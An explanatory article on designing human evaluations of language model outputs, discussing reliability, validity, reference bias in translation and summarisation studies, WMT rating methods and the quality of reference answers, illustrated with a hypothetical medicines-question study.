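# Designing human evaluation of language model outputs: reference answers, outside lookup and annotator consistency

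## What a human evaluation study measures

Human evaluation of language model outputs means asking people to rate, compare or rank text that a language model has written. Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers use the ratings to choose between versions of a model, and researchers use them to judge whether a model is good enough for a job such as translating a contract or answering a patient. The scores depend on the text, but also on who the annotators (the people rating the outputs) are, what they see on the screen, what question they answer, and how the researchers combine hundreds of ratings into one number.

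Language models now do much of this grading. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found that more of the 2025 conference papers it surveyed used model graders than human evaluation. Human ratings still matter because researchers check the automated graders against them. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a policy chatbot for students, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and human annotators both scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Their average scores were close on whether the answers stuck to the documents supplied (1.67 and 1.63), but on correctness the model averaged 1.44 and the annotators 1.24. The human scores were needed to show that the model graded more generously. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) warns that human ratings may themselves be wrong, in which case a close match with them is little evidence that a model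 grades well.

### The parts of a study

Suppose a team has $7,000 to find out which of two assistants, A and B, gives more correct answers to questions about medicines.

The team starts with prompts, the questions it sends to each assistant, such as "Can I take ibuprofen while I'm on warfarin?" (warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting). Each assistant's reply is an output. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same assistant can answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next. Researchers call each separate output for a prompt a seed, although strictly the seed is the number that starts the random sampling.

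Annotators then read each output and answer a question about it, which here is how correct the output is on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose A answers the warfarin question twice and two annotators rate both outputs. They give the first output 5 and 4, and the second 2 and 3, so A averages 3.5 on that prompt. The team averages A's results across all prompts to get its system score, does the same for B, and compares the two scores.

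That 3.5 doesn't show that one of the two outputs was poor, which a patient would want to know. Any summary loses information, and the choice of summary can determine the result. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* compares Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini on questions about 20 cancer medicines. Both had a median accuracy of 100%, but their means were 92.7% and 97.6%.

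The response format matters too. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues asked 20 people to evaluate the same eight outputs, two from each of four models, with five people using each of four response formats.

| Format | What the annotator does | How the answers become a system score | Mean time per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Answers yes or no to whether the output meets a criterion | Count of yes answers | 33 minutes |
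| 1 to 5 scale | Gives each output a number | Mean rating | 26 minutes |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two outputs | Number of wins | 61 minutes |
| Ranking, in a short form | Picks the best and worst of four outputs | Plus 1 for each best, minus 1 for each worst | 38 minutes |

GPT-4 ranked first under every format, but the model Luminous-Base ranked second in pairwise choice and third in the other three. With five people per format, chance could easily explain that difference, so the study is better evidence about how long each format takes and how annoying annotators find it than about how the models rank. The time needed for pairwise choice also depends on the number of outputs. It took so long in this study because eight outputs make 28 pairs. A team comparing one output from each of two assistants has only one pair per prompt, which removes most of that disadvantage.

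Pairwise choice has a different drawback for the medicines team. If A beats B on most prompts, the team learns that A is better but not whether A is good, and both could be dangerous. A rating scale gives at least some information about how good each one is.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which the ratings would come out the same if the team ran the study again. Validity is the extent to which the ratings measure the quality the team meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues connect the two ideas to two kinds of error: random error is a problem of reliability, and systematic error a problem of validity. In a simplified form:

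rating = true quality + systematic error + random error

Collecting more ratings reduces random error, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it doesn't reduce systematic error. Systematic error distorts a comparison between two assistants only when it favours one of them. If annotators overrate every output by half a point, for example, both assistants gain half a point and the gap between them is still correct.

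Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the warfarin example, B says clearly and confidently that ibuprofen is fine at normal doses, while A advises against the combination in a clumsy paragraph. Three annotators with no medical training each give B's answer a 5 and A's a 3, and they give the same ratings a month later. These ratings are very reliable, but they favor the wrong answer. Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin, so a pharmacist would have given B's answer a 1. Adding more annotators without medical training would only make the team more confident that B is better.

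In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians sort answers from GPT-3, an early language model, into high and low accuracy. Lay people then judged whether each answer in a mix of these and doctors' answers was valid, without knowing the source. They rated 95% of the high-accuracy answers, 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 81% of the doctors' answers as valid. The low-accuracy group included answers that the physicians found merely doubtful, so 87% is not the rate at which people believed false answers. The results still show that these annotators' ratings could reveal little about correctness.

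Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, point to the halo effect, a psychological bias in which an overall impression affects how people judge separate traits. Text that is easy to read tends to seem true, and language models write very readable text.

Ratings of a model can also reflect what people were told about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six models and a landing page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Before use, the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The description made no difference to the quality of the finished work, which depended on which model people had. These were impressions of a whole session rather than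 ratings of single outputs, and the effect may be smaller for an annotator who reads one answer at a time.

How much a team should trust consistent ratings depends on the kind of consistency. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) examines models, not people, as graders. Their scores for different symptoms were highly consistent with one another, but this internal consistency was unrelated to validity (a correlation of 0.02). A grader can let the same mistaken impression affect its score for every symptom. Agreement between differently worded versions of the same instructions was more closely related to validity (a correlation of 0.71). Some consistency checks can therefore expose a bad grader, but passing them doesn't prove that a grader is good.

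### Why the quality being judged comes first

A team needs to define what its ratings are supposed to measure before it can ask whether they are valid. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, suggest asking of any evaluation what would make one system better than another. This question helps because the names researchers give to qualities don't reliably show what was measured. Of three studies that reported on "fluency", one gave almost no definition, another meant grammatical text, and a third meant text that was both grammatical and logical, so the same two systems could rank differently depending on the study.

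Belz and colleagues also sort qualities by whether the annotator compares the output with nothing, the input, a target output, or something outside the system. This is the practical part of their classification for designing the annotator's screen.

Judging factual correctness means comparing an output with the facts about the world. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how a study worked, lists factual accuracy under judgements that rely on outside information. An annotator who does not already know the answer needs a way to find it, such as a source to consult or a reference answer, which the team prepared in advance and treats as correct. Coverage is how much of a document's content appears in a summary, so the annotator needs the document but does not have to judge whether it is true. Adequacy in translation is how fully the translation carries the original's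 meaning. Judging it requires the original text and an annotator who reads both languages, or a trusted translation for comparison. General preference is the least demanding to judge, since the annotator needs only the prompt and the outputs.

Confusing agreement with a source, similarity to a reference answer, and correctness produces wrong scores even when every annotator is careful. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes a chatbot for rheumatology patients that told a user no drug of a certain class was approved for a form of spinal arthritis. The guideline that the chatbot worked from supported this answer but was out of date. A careful annotator who saw only the guideline would mark the answer as right, while an equally careful one who had the current list of approvals would mark it as wrong. Similarity to a reference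 answer is also separate from correctness, because an output can differ from the reference answer and still be true.

Annotators notice when a study is vague about what it measures. In an experiment by Popp and colleagues, annotators saw a source text, a question and a generated answer, and many were unsure whether to judge how faithful the answer was to the text or how well it responded to the question. Nearly half had trouble deciding whether a text was "honest", one of the qualities on their form.

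Preference ratings may be an especially unreliable measure of correctness. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that they give too little weight to factual accuracy, and that both people and models tend to favour answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. It helps to ask about preference and correctness separately. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three annotators compared ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to 70 real queries about drug treatment, without knowing who wrote which, and judged information quality, preference, correctness and language separately. Even with separate questions, annotators may not judge each criterion independently. Those in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to merge the given criteria into a few broad impressions, and to treat length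 and the number of references as signs of quality.

### What the medicines team has to decide

The team wants to measure correctness but hasn't yet defined it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a sequence from the social sciences that starts with a broad idea, narrows it to an explicit definition, builds an instrument to fit that definition, and only then takes measurements. The instrument includes the annotators' guidelines and the rule for combining scores. They also stress that an instrument that is valid in one setting may not be valid in another, so a scale that works for pharmacists could fail with lay annotators.

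*Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5* (Cornelison, Axon and colleagues, 2025) shows what the team's definition might look like. The researchers asked the model, which is now very old, whether each of 87 non-prescription medicines was safe for pregnant women, and rated its answers against UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. For correctness, a 5 meant a correct response, a 4 small omissions, a 3 one significant error, a 2 a vague or partly true answer, and a 1 an untrue one. They rated completeness and safety on separate scales. Using separate scales was wise, because the median was 5 for both correctness and safety even though eight answers failed to mention situations in which a woman should avoid the medicine. However, an omission could lower an answer's score for both correctness and completeness, so the medicines team will have to specify which scale covers a missing warning.

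Elangovan and colleagues dispute even the 1 to 5 scale. They argue that such scales record how correct an answer feels, and would rather have annotators check individual facts. The cancer-medicine comparison of Copilot and Gemini did roughly this, using a weighted count of true, partly true and false statements. Such checking takes preparation, and fatal and trivial errors may count equally unless someone sets the weights. The invented team keeps its scale, which is quick to use and easy to explain, but accepts that the rest of the design will need to support it.

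Most of the remaining choices must be funded from the same $7,000. A pharmacist costs more per hour than a layperson, and annotators who spend time looking up one answer have less time to rate others.

- Do annotators see a reference answer while they rate, or do they rate without one?
- If there is a reference answer, who writes it, and who checks it for mistakes?
- What else is on the screen: the assistants' names, a machine's suggested rating, a checklist of errors?
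- May annotators look things up, and in which sources?
- How will the team find out whether annotators agree with one another, and whether each of them would give the same rating again?
- How many prompts should there be, and how many outputs per prompt from each assistant?
- How many annotators does the study need, with what expertise, and which outputs should each of them rate?
- What must the team write down so that someone else could repeat the study?

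## How seeing a reference answer changes ratings

Suppose one of the medicines team's prompts is "My new blood pressure tablets make me dizzy when I stand up. What can I do?" A pharmacist's reference answer tells the patient to stand up slowly, sit down if they feel faint, and ask their doctor whether they need a lower dose. Assistant A gives almost the same advice and wording. Assistant B tells the patient to avoid getting dehydrated, to ask a pharmacist whether another medicine is adding to the problem, and not to stop the tablets without medical advice. Both answers are sound. An annotator who sees only the prompt and the outputs might give each of them a 4. If the annotator could also see the pharmacist's answer, they might give A a 5 and B a 3.

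This could happen in two ways. The annotator might reward A for using similar words in a similar order to the reference answer. Translation researchers call this reference bias, and it would be a kind of anchoring, in which something seen beforehand influences a later judgement. Or the annotator might read both outputs carefully and correctly notice that B leaves out everything the pharmacist recommended. The annotator would then be judging how much of the pharmacist's answer B contains, when the team wanted to know whether B is correct.

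Training might teach annotators to look past wording, but it won't help those who already do so and are answering a different question from the one the team intended. Most of the relevant experiments come from translation and summarisation.

### The dispute over reference bias in translation

In source-based rating, a bilingual annotator compares a machine translation with the original text. In reference-based rating, the annotator compares it with a professional's translation instead, so they only need to read the target language. Reference-based rating only works if annotators recognise a good translation when its wording differs from the professional's.

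Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of reference changes ratings by showing different annotators different references for the same machine translations. They used Chinese news sentences that four teams of professionals had each translated into English. The teams followed the same guidelines, but their translations had an average similarity of only 0.33 on Meteor, a measure of shared words and word order that runs from 0 to 1. Fomicheva and Specia chose the 100 sentences, out of 919, whose machine translations were much closer to some references than to others.

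Twenty native English speakers, all translators or researchers with a relevant degree, rated the same 100 outputs. They worked in four groups of five, and each group saw a different human translation as the reference. They rated how much of the reference's meaning each output expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Five more annotators, who could read Chinese, did the same using the original sentence instead of a reference.

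If references don't affect ratings, two annotators should agree equally well whether or not they saw the same one. Fomicheva and Specia measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Pairs who shared a reference had an average kappa of 0.197, and pairs with different references 0.163. For the annotators who read the Chinese it was 0.190. The average ratings also differed between the groups:

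| Reference shown | Mean rating, 1 to 5 | Word overlap between the outputs and this reference (BLEU, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias annotators, who favour outputs that make the same choices as the reference. The mean ratings from their groups of annotators don't fit that explanation very well. The outputs overlapped least with reference 4 as measured by BLEU, an automatic score that counts the short runs of words two texts share, but the annotators who saw that reference gave the highest ratings. Four references are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign among these four that more overlap led to higher ratings overall.

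One of the paper's examples can also be read in two ways. The machine output was "But all this is beyond the control of you." Annotators who saw reference 1, "But all this is beyond your control", gave it an average of 3.4, although their group was the strictest overall. Those who saw reference 3, "However, not everything is up to you to decide", gave it 2.0. The difference could be due to how closely the output's wording matches each reference, but it could also be due to meaning. Reference 3 allows that some things are up to you, while reference 1 and the output do not. The annotators were asked how much of the reference's meaning the output expressed, so the low rating from the reference 3 group may have been fair.

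### What the re-analysis found

In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed Fomicheva and Specia's data and found mistakes in the statistics. The original analysis relied on confidence intervals, which show how far an average might move if someone repeated the study. The intervals for same-reference and different-reference pairs did not overlap, which suggested a real difference.

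Researchers usually calculate such an interval with a method called the bootstrap. If a study has 40 pairs of annotators, the researcher draws 40 pairs at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and averages their kappas. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of those averages forms the interval. Fomicheva and Specia's code drew only 20 pairs at a time, didn't put them back, and repeated the draw 50 times. It then used far too narrow a range of the averages as the interval. When Ma and colleagues corrected only that range, the two intervals overlapped, and they still overlapped after the other corrections.

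Overlap doesn't prove that the references had no effect, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test would find a difference. The corrected intervals may also still be too narrow, because the 190 pairs come from only 20 people. One eccentric annotator affects 19 pairs, but the bootstrap treats every pair as separate evidence. When Ma and colleagues compared the pairs one by one, the kappa of a same-reference pair differed significantly from that of a different-reference pair in 13% of comparisons, but two same-reference pairs differed almost as often, in 12%. The agreement figures therefore provide very little evidence of reference bias.

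Ma and colleagues conclude that ordinary differences between annotators could explain the gap between the group means. Within one group, the annotators' personal averages differed by as much as 0.97, which is more than the 0.76 between the highest and lowest group means.

However, this compares individual annotators' averages with averages over groups of five. Strict and lenient annotators partly cancel out within a group, so group means should lie much closer together than individual averages do. The ranges within the four groups were 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.33 between annotators and about 0.15 between averages of five. Four such averages would typically span about 0.3, well below the observed 0.76. This calculation is rough, and the groups may have differed in some other way, but it suggests that some references made annotators stricter than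 others did.

The extra strictness caused by seeing a reference answer distorts a comparison between two assistants only when it lowers one assistant's ratings more than the other's. Ma and colleagues designed their own experiment, which comes closer to testing for this.

### A test with corrected outputs

To test whether annotators mark down good translations for unfamiliar wording, the researchers needed a measure of quality that didn't depend on similarity to an ordinary reference. They had professional translators correct the machine's output, a process called post-editing. The translators saw the source and the output but no reference, and didn't know the purpose of the study. A good translation with unusual wording would need few corrections, so it would closely resemble its corrected version.

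Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, then rated the outputs from 0 to 100 in two separate runs. One run showed an ordinary reference beside each output, and the other showed the corrected version. Ma and colleagues adjusted the ratings for how strict each worker was, then averaged at least 15 per output. Reference bias would make some outputs score well against the corrected version and badly against the ordinary reference, or the reverse.

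Very few outputs did either. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.885 for Fomicheva and Specia's 100 Chinese-English outputs and 0.854 for 70 English-Spanish ones. BLEU scores, which are based on shared words, correlated at only 0.399 and 0.588 with the ratings against corrected versions. If the workers had mainly been looking for shared words, their ratings should have diverged in the same way.

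One output in each language pair clearly broke the pattern. In the Chinese-English case, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish case, the source was "A straightforward man", the machine translation was "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple, unpretentious man), and the reference was "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both translations are acceptable, but workers who rated the output low against the reference had noticed a real difference in meaning.

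The two studies can detect different effects. Fomicheva and Specia changed the reference and kept the outputs the same, so they could detect any influence a reference has, including greater strictness. But they had no independent measure of quality, so they couldn't tell which group's ratings were right. Agreement was also low throughout. Ma and colleagues had such a measure and many more ratings per output. But they couldn't detect a general shift in strictness, because adjusting for each worker's average removes it, and it wouldn't affect a correlation anyway.

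Their design also can't rule out a modest bias. A correlation of 0.885 means the two sets of ratings share about 78% of their variation, and the rest could be noise, bias or both. The researchers also didn't test whether the choice of reference can change the ranking of two systems. Still, Fomicheva and Specia had picked the Chinese-English sentences because the references varied so much in how similar they were to the output. If annotators strongly rewarded similarity, the effect should have been easy to see in these sentences.

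The two studies suggest that annotators rating translations mostly don't penalize wording that differs from the reference, but can mark down a good output when the reference means something different or is wrong. Later papers don't always report the 2017 result from Ma and colleagues accurately. *REBEAL* (2026) cites them as extending the bias finding and showing that low-quality references produce stronger bias and lower agreement. Ma and colleagues showed neither effect, and their abstract reports no significant evidence of reference bias. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) describes the result correctly, even though it opposes rating translations without the source.

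### When the reference changes which system wins

A reference summary can change what annotators are judging more than a reference translation can. Two good translations of a sentence should mean nearly the same thing, but two good summaries of an article may differ in content because each writer decides what to leave out.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, set out to measure salience, which they define as including all of an article's important information and only that. They collected ratings of the same news summaries in four ways:

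- Annotators rated how much they liked a summary, without seeing the article.
- Annotators read the article and rated how well the summary covered its important information (reference-free rating).
- Annotators rated how similar the summary's content was to a reference summary (reference-based rating).
- Annotators checked which individual facts from the reference summary appeared in the output.

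The comparison covered 100 articles and 12 summarisation systems, with three annotators per summary. The first three methods used a scale from 1 to 5.

Across the 12 systems, reference-free and reference-based ratings had a correlation of -0.247, even though both are supposed to measure salience. With so few systems, that is hard to distinguish from no relationship, and Liu and colleagues describe it as near zero. A team that switched from one method to the other could choose a different system.

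The ratings from annotators who read the article also had a problem. They correlated at 0.926 with the ratings from annotators who never saw the article, and at 0.875 with summary length. An annotator who hasn't seen the article can't know whether a summary covers its main points. The annotators who read it may still have relied on a general preference for longer, fuller text, or the longer summaries may have covered more and people also happened to like them.

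In a small follow-up by Liu and colleagues, personal taste predicted annotators' ratings better than other annotators' ratings did, which supports the first explanation. The follow-up covered four annotators who had rated around 20 examples. Their ratings with the article correlated at 0.404 on average with their own ratings without it, but at only 0.188 with other annotators' ratings with the article.

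Longer summaries also tended to score worse against the references, with a correlation of -0.550. The references averaged about 55 words, while the systems' summaries averaged between 56 and 78. Including a useful extra point would make a summary less similar to the reference.

Liu and colleagues' second comparison included GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model, and T0, another model that follows written instructions. BART and BRIO are smaller models trained specifically to summarise.

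| Summary written by | Mean length in words | Coverage, with the article | Liking, without the article | Share of the reference's facts found | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.76 | 3.72 | 0.268 | 2.74 |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.52 | 3.58 | 0.367 | 2.93 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.49 | 3.51 | 0.429 | 3.07 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.24 | 3.33 | 0.295 | 2.84 |
| The reference's author | 54.9 | 2.94 | 2.85 | not rated | not rated |

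GPT-3 ranked first when annotators had the article and last when they had the reference. Length can't explain its lead over BART, since their summaries were equally long on average. GPT-3 may have ranked last with the reference because BART and BRIO were trained on examples of the kind of summary this dataset contains, while GPT-3 selected content without that training. The annotators also liked the reference summaries least of all, so it is doubtful that these should be called a "gold standard".

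Which ranking is more useful depends on what the summaries are for. A publisher that wants every summary to select the same kind of content as its existing ones should care about the reference-based ranking, in which GPT-3 loses, while one that wants summaries its readers will like has more reason to care about the other ranking. Neither clearly measures salience, which is what Liu and colleagues wanted to measure. They recommend that researchers first define the quality they want to measure and then choose a method that fits it.

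Measuring agreement between annotators wouldn't have exposed the problem. Annotators agreed most when they had nothing to check the summary against. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.35 in that case, compared with 0.27 when they had the reference and 0.22 when they had the article. Agreement was much higher, about 0.75, when annotators checked individual facts, but those facts came from the reference summary and so reflected its author's choices about what to include.

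All of these systems date from 2022 or earlier, and the gaps could differ with current models. Two more recent studies varied the number of references, but they tested language models as graders, not human annotators. In *MORQA* (2025), a test on open-ended medical questions, the graders saw zero to three expert answers. Showing the graders several expert answers instead of one generally raised the correlation between their scores and human ratings by 5 to 10 percentage points. This didn't hold consistently for a set of questions about skin conditions, possibly because the experts' answers varied so much.

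The effect was less predictable in *HoWToBench* (2026), which tests writing ability. The paper tested two models as graders, each with three grading methods, and measured how well the scores of whole systems correlated with the benchmark's standard. Removing the reference lowered the correlation in four of the six cases, but raised it from 0.160 to 0.697 for Gemini with the simplest method. A reference can evidently make a recent model's grading much worse under one method and better under another. People who rate recent models' outputs may react differently, which a team can check in its own pilot.

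### Why translation campaigns moved to showing the source

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a large yearly comparison of translation systems. For years, its organisers used reference-based rating for translation into English. Ma and colleagues list the practical reasons for this. Many more people are qualified to do it, and it takes less time and effort than reading two languages. Annotators who rate against the source may also differ in how well they know the source language, which makes ratings less consistent. Showing both texts doesn't necessarily help, because crowd workers are likely to skip the source if they have a reference to read.

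These savings have a drawback, as seen in the 2022 campaign. Kocmi, Bawden and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT22)*, report that crowd workers submitted 510,451 ratings of translations into English, but only 187,922 came from workers who passed the quality checks. For other language pairs, the organisers hired professional annotators and showed them the source.

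One argument for showing annotators the source is that it defines what a translation should mean. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal could be Ravi's or Mohan's. A translator may choose one reading out of necessity or habit, and an annotator who sees only that translation will think the other reading is a mistake. An annotator who reads the original can see that both are possible. Gain and colleagues accept that a reference is useful as additional evidence, but they don't want annotators to trust it over the source.

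The second argument is that machine translation has caught up with the references, so it makes little sense to treat a human translation as the standard when some of the outputs may be better. Source-based rating avoids this problem because annotators rate the human translation alongside the machine outputs, without assuming it is correct. When the 2022 organisers did this for English to Czech, one online system ranked between the two human translations. In reference-based rating, annotators can't rate the reference because it is the standard, so the organisers need a second human translation to compare people with machines.

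Showing annotators a reference translation may have contributed to a mistaken claim in 2019, when WMT's ratings suggested that the best German-English system had matched human translators. The annotators had compared both the system's output and a human translation with a second human translation, the reference. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, found that the system's output was much more like the reference (a BLEU score of 35.9 out of 100) than the competing human translation was (21.9). If annotators favoured translations that resembled the reference, the human translator would have been at a disadvantage.

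Toral then asked two translators and one non-translator to rank all three versions of 317 sentences while seeing the German source and its context. One translator preferred the competing human translation for 46% of sentences and the machine's for 34%, with ties for the rest. The other preferred the human version for 57% and the machine's for 35%. Both also preferred the competing human translation to the one WMT had used as its reference, so in their view the campaign had judged the better human translation against the worse one.

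Toral concludes that reference bias seems to have played a part in the 2019 result. That is plausible, but the new evaluation also used translators in place of crowd workers and researchers, gave them more context, and asked for rankings instead of scores. Expertise may have mattered as much as the reference did. The non-translator, who also saw the German source, still preferred the machine's version to the competing human one by 66% to 19%.

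The 2022 campaign offers a cleaner comparison. Three of the roughly 20 near-native speakers of Livonian, a critically endangered language of Latvia, rated English-Livonian translations from 0 to 100, both with and without a reference translation.

| System | Mean rating with the source | Mean rating with a reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAL-SJTU | 46.2 | 39.5 | -6.7 |
| HuaweiTSC | 36.9 | 31.0 | -5.9 |
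| TartuNLP | 36.3 | 31.8 | -4.5 |
| Liv4ever | 33.8 | 31.5 | -2.3 |
| NiuTrans | 17.9 | 18.3 | +0.4 |

The same systems came first and last whether annotators saw the source or a reference. With a reference, ratings fell for every system except the worst, which fits the idea that references make annotators stricter. In the middle of the ranking, Liv4ever was significantly behind HuaweiTSC and TartuNLP when annotators saw the source, but the three were statistically tied when they saw a reference. The same annotators worked with both texts, so differences in expertise can't explain this change. However, three annotators and five systems are too few to tell how often a reference would change a ranking.

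Some evidence suggests that the choice of method matters less for whole systems. In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019), professional translators rated a set of English-German systems both ways, and the results had a correlation of 0.90. The paper concludes that human evaluation is robust to the choice of method, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be almost perfect or fairly modest.

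Researchers don't fully agree on whether to rate translations against the source or a reference. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) favours the source, citing an earlier study in which source-based rating gave more reliable results overall. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) still lists the choice as an open question and notes that reference-based rating remains the main method for some language pairs. In 2023, WMT's organisers switched to source-based rating for every language pair and stopped using the crowd workers who had rated translations into English.

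Annotators who see the source can judge directly whether the translation says what the original says, which is what the campaign is meant to measure. This is a reason to show the source even without proof that annotators reward familiar wording. A campaign that can afford bilingual annotators has little reason to make them compare the output with someone else's translation instead.

### When to show a reference answer

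The medicines team can't simply copy the translators, because a question about medicines doesn't contain its own answer. Without a reference answer, annotators with no medical training would have only their impressions to go on, and Shekar and colleagues showed that lay readers' impressions can be a poor guide to correctness.

A reference answer is most useful for closed questions, which have one correct answer or very few. In *CLEV* (2025), a study of methods for grading answers to questions, annotators see the question, one or more reference answers and the model's output. They give the output a 1 if it means the same as any of the reference answers, however it is phrased, and a 0 if it contains factual errors or misses something crucial. When a question has only one right answer, checking whether the output matches the reference is nearly the same as checking whether it is correct, provided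 that the reference is right.

The warfarin question is close to this kind. Suppose the pharmacist's reference answer is "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor who knows you take warfarin has told you to, because the combination can cause serious bleeding." Assistant B's confident statement that ibuprofen is fine at normal doses contradicts this answer, and an annotator who reads carefully can notice that without knowing any pharmacology. The pharmacist also has to write the answer only once, and the team can use it for every output that A and B produce for the prompt. This saves money compared with paying pharmacists to rate everything, which matters on a budget of $7,000.

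Even here, the reference answer covers only what its author thought to include. Suppose A correctly advises against ibuprofen but adds that naproxen is a safe alternative, which is dangerous advice because naproxen also raises the risk of bleeding. The reference answer doesn't mention naproxen, so an annotator without medical training may ignore the addition or give A credit for being helpful. If A had added something true, the same annotator might have marked it down for straying from the reference. The team could let annotators flag claims that the reference answer doesn't settle, then send those claims to the pharmacist.

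For open questions, such as the one about dizziness, a full reference answer is more likely to mislead. A good reply could make many different points, and the pharmacist's answer contains only some of them. Annotators who follow it closely will reward the assistant that chose the same points, much as scoring against reference summaries in Liu and colleagues' study favoured systems that chose the same content. Annotators with the right expertise can judge such an answer directly, so a reference helps them less and could make their ratings worse.

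The wording of the instructions probably matters too. Fomicheva and Specia asked annotators how much of the reference's meaning the output expressed, so any difference in content counted against the output. The medicines team can instead ask whether the output is correct and describe the reference as one example of a good answer. Gain and colleagues recommend something similar for translation, with the reference serving only as supporting evidence. But their experiments tested automatic metrics, so they don't show whether human annotators can follow such an instruction.

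The team can test this before spending most of its money. One group of annotators could rate a sample of outputs from both assistants with reference answers, while a similar group rates the same outputs without them. The team should then compare the gap between the assistants as well as the average ratings. Suppose A scores 3.9 and B 3.6 without reference answers, and A scores 3.3 and B 3.0 with them. The annotators have become stricter, but A still leads by 0.3. If A instead scores 3.1 and B 3.4 with reference answers, B now leads. A small pilot could produce such a reversal by chance, so the pharmacist should read the outputs whose ratings moved most and check whether annotators used the reference answers to catch real errors or marked down good advice because the reference answers didn't include it.

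## Writing and checking reference answers

A reference answer can help annotators judge correctness only if it is correct itself. Some translation evaluation campaigns let researchers check this by having annotators rate the human reference alongside the machine outputs.

*REBEAL* brings together WMT results from 2022 to 2024 in which annotators marked each error in a translation and rated how serious it was. The human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three from 2024.

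| Year | Languages | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
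| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

Two ranks in one row mean that the campaign had two references. A segment is a sentence or short passage.

The most likely explanation is that the machines got better, not that the references got worse. Annotators marked errors in 19% to 42% of reference segments in 2024, compared with 30% to 87% in the two earlier years. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because annotators and guidelines changed from year to year. Three language pairs are also too few to show that machines now beat human translators in general. But even a reference with relatively few errors can be worse than many of the outputs compared with it. The English-Spanish reference had the lowest share of segments with errors in the table and still ranked eighth.

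Many of the marked errors are small. For example, annotators almost never classed problems of style as major. Wrong names are more worrying. They made up between 2.6% and 14.7% of the errors in the three sets of references where they were counted separately, and at least 19% of them were major in each set. The equivalent in the medicines study would be a reference answer that names the wrong drug.

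References can be worse than expected outside translation too. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) mixed outputs from four language models with the reference texts from three datasets of product descriptions, how-to guides and professional summaries of news articles. They told the annotators that every text was a chatbot's reply. One group checked each text for a list of errors and then rated its quality from 1 to 5. A second group rated quality only.

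Among annotators who checked for errors, the references had the lowest average quality score of the five sources, at 3.50, just below the next lowest model at 3.51. In the other group they came third, with 3.62, so Hosking and colleagues' report that the references scored lowest is true only of the first group. The references also had the highest rate of marked factual errors, at 8.3%, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% for the models. However, these annotators were crowd workers, and in a later experiment in the same paper crowd workers missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found. The safest conclusion is that the references were no better than the output of models from 2023.

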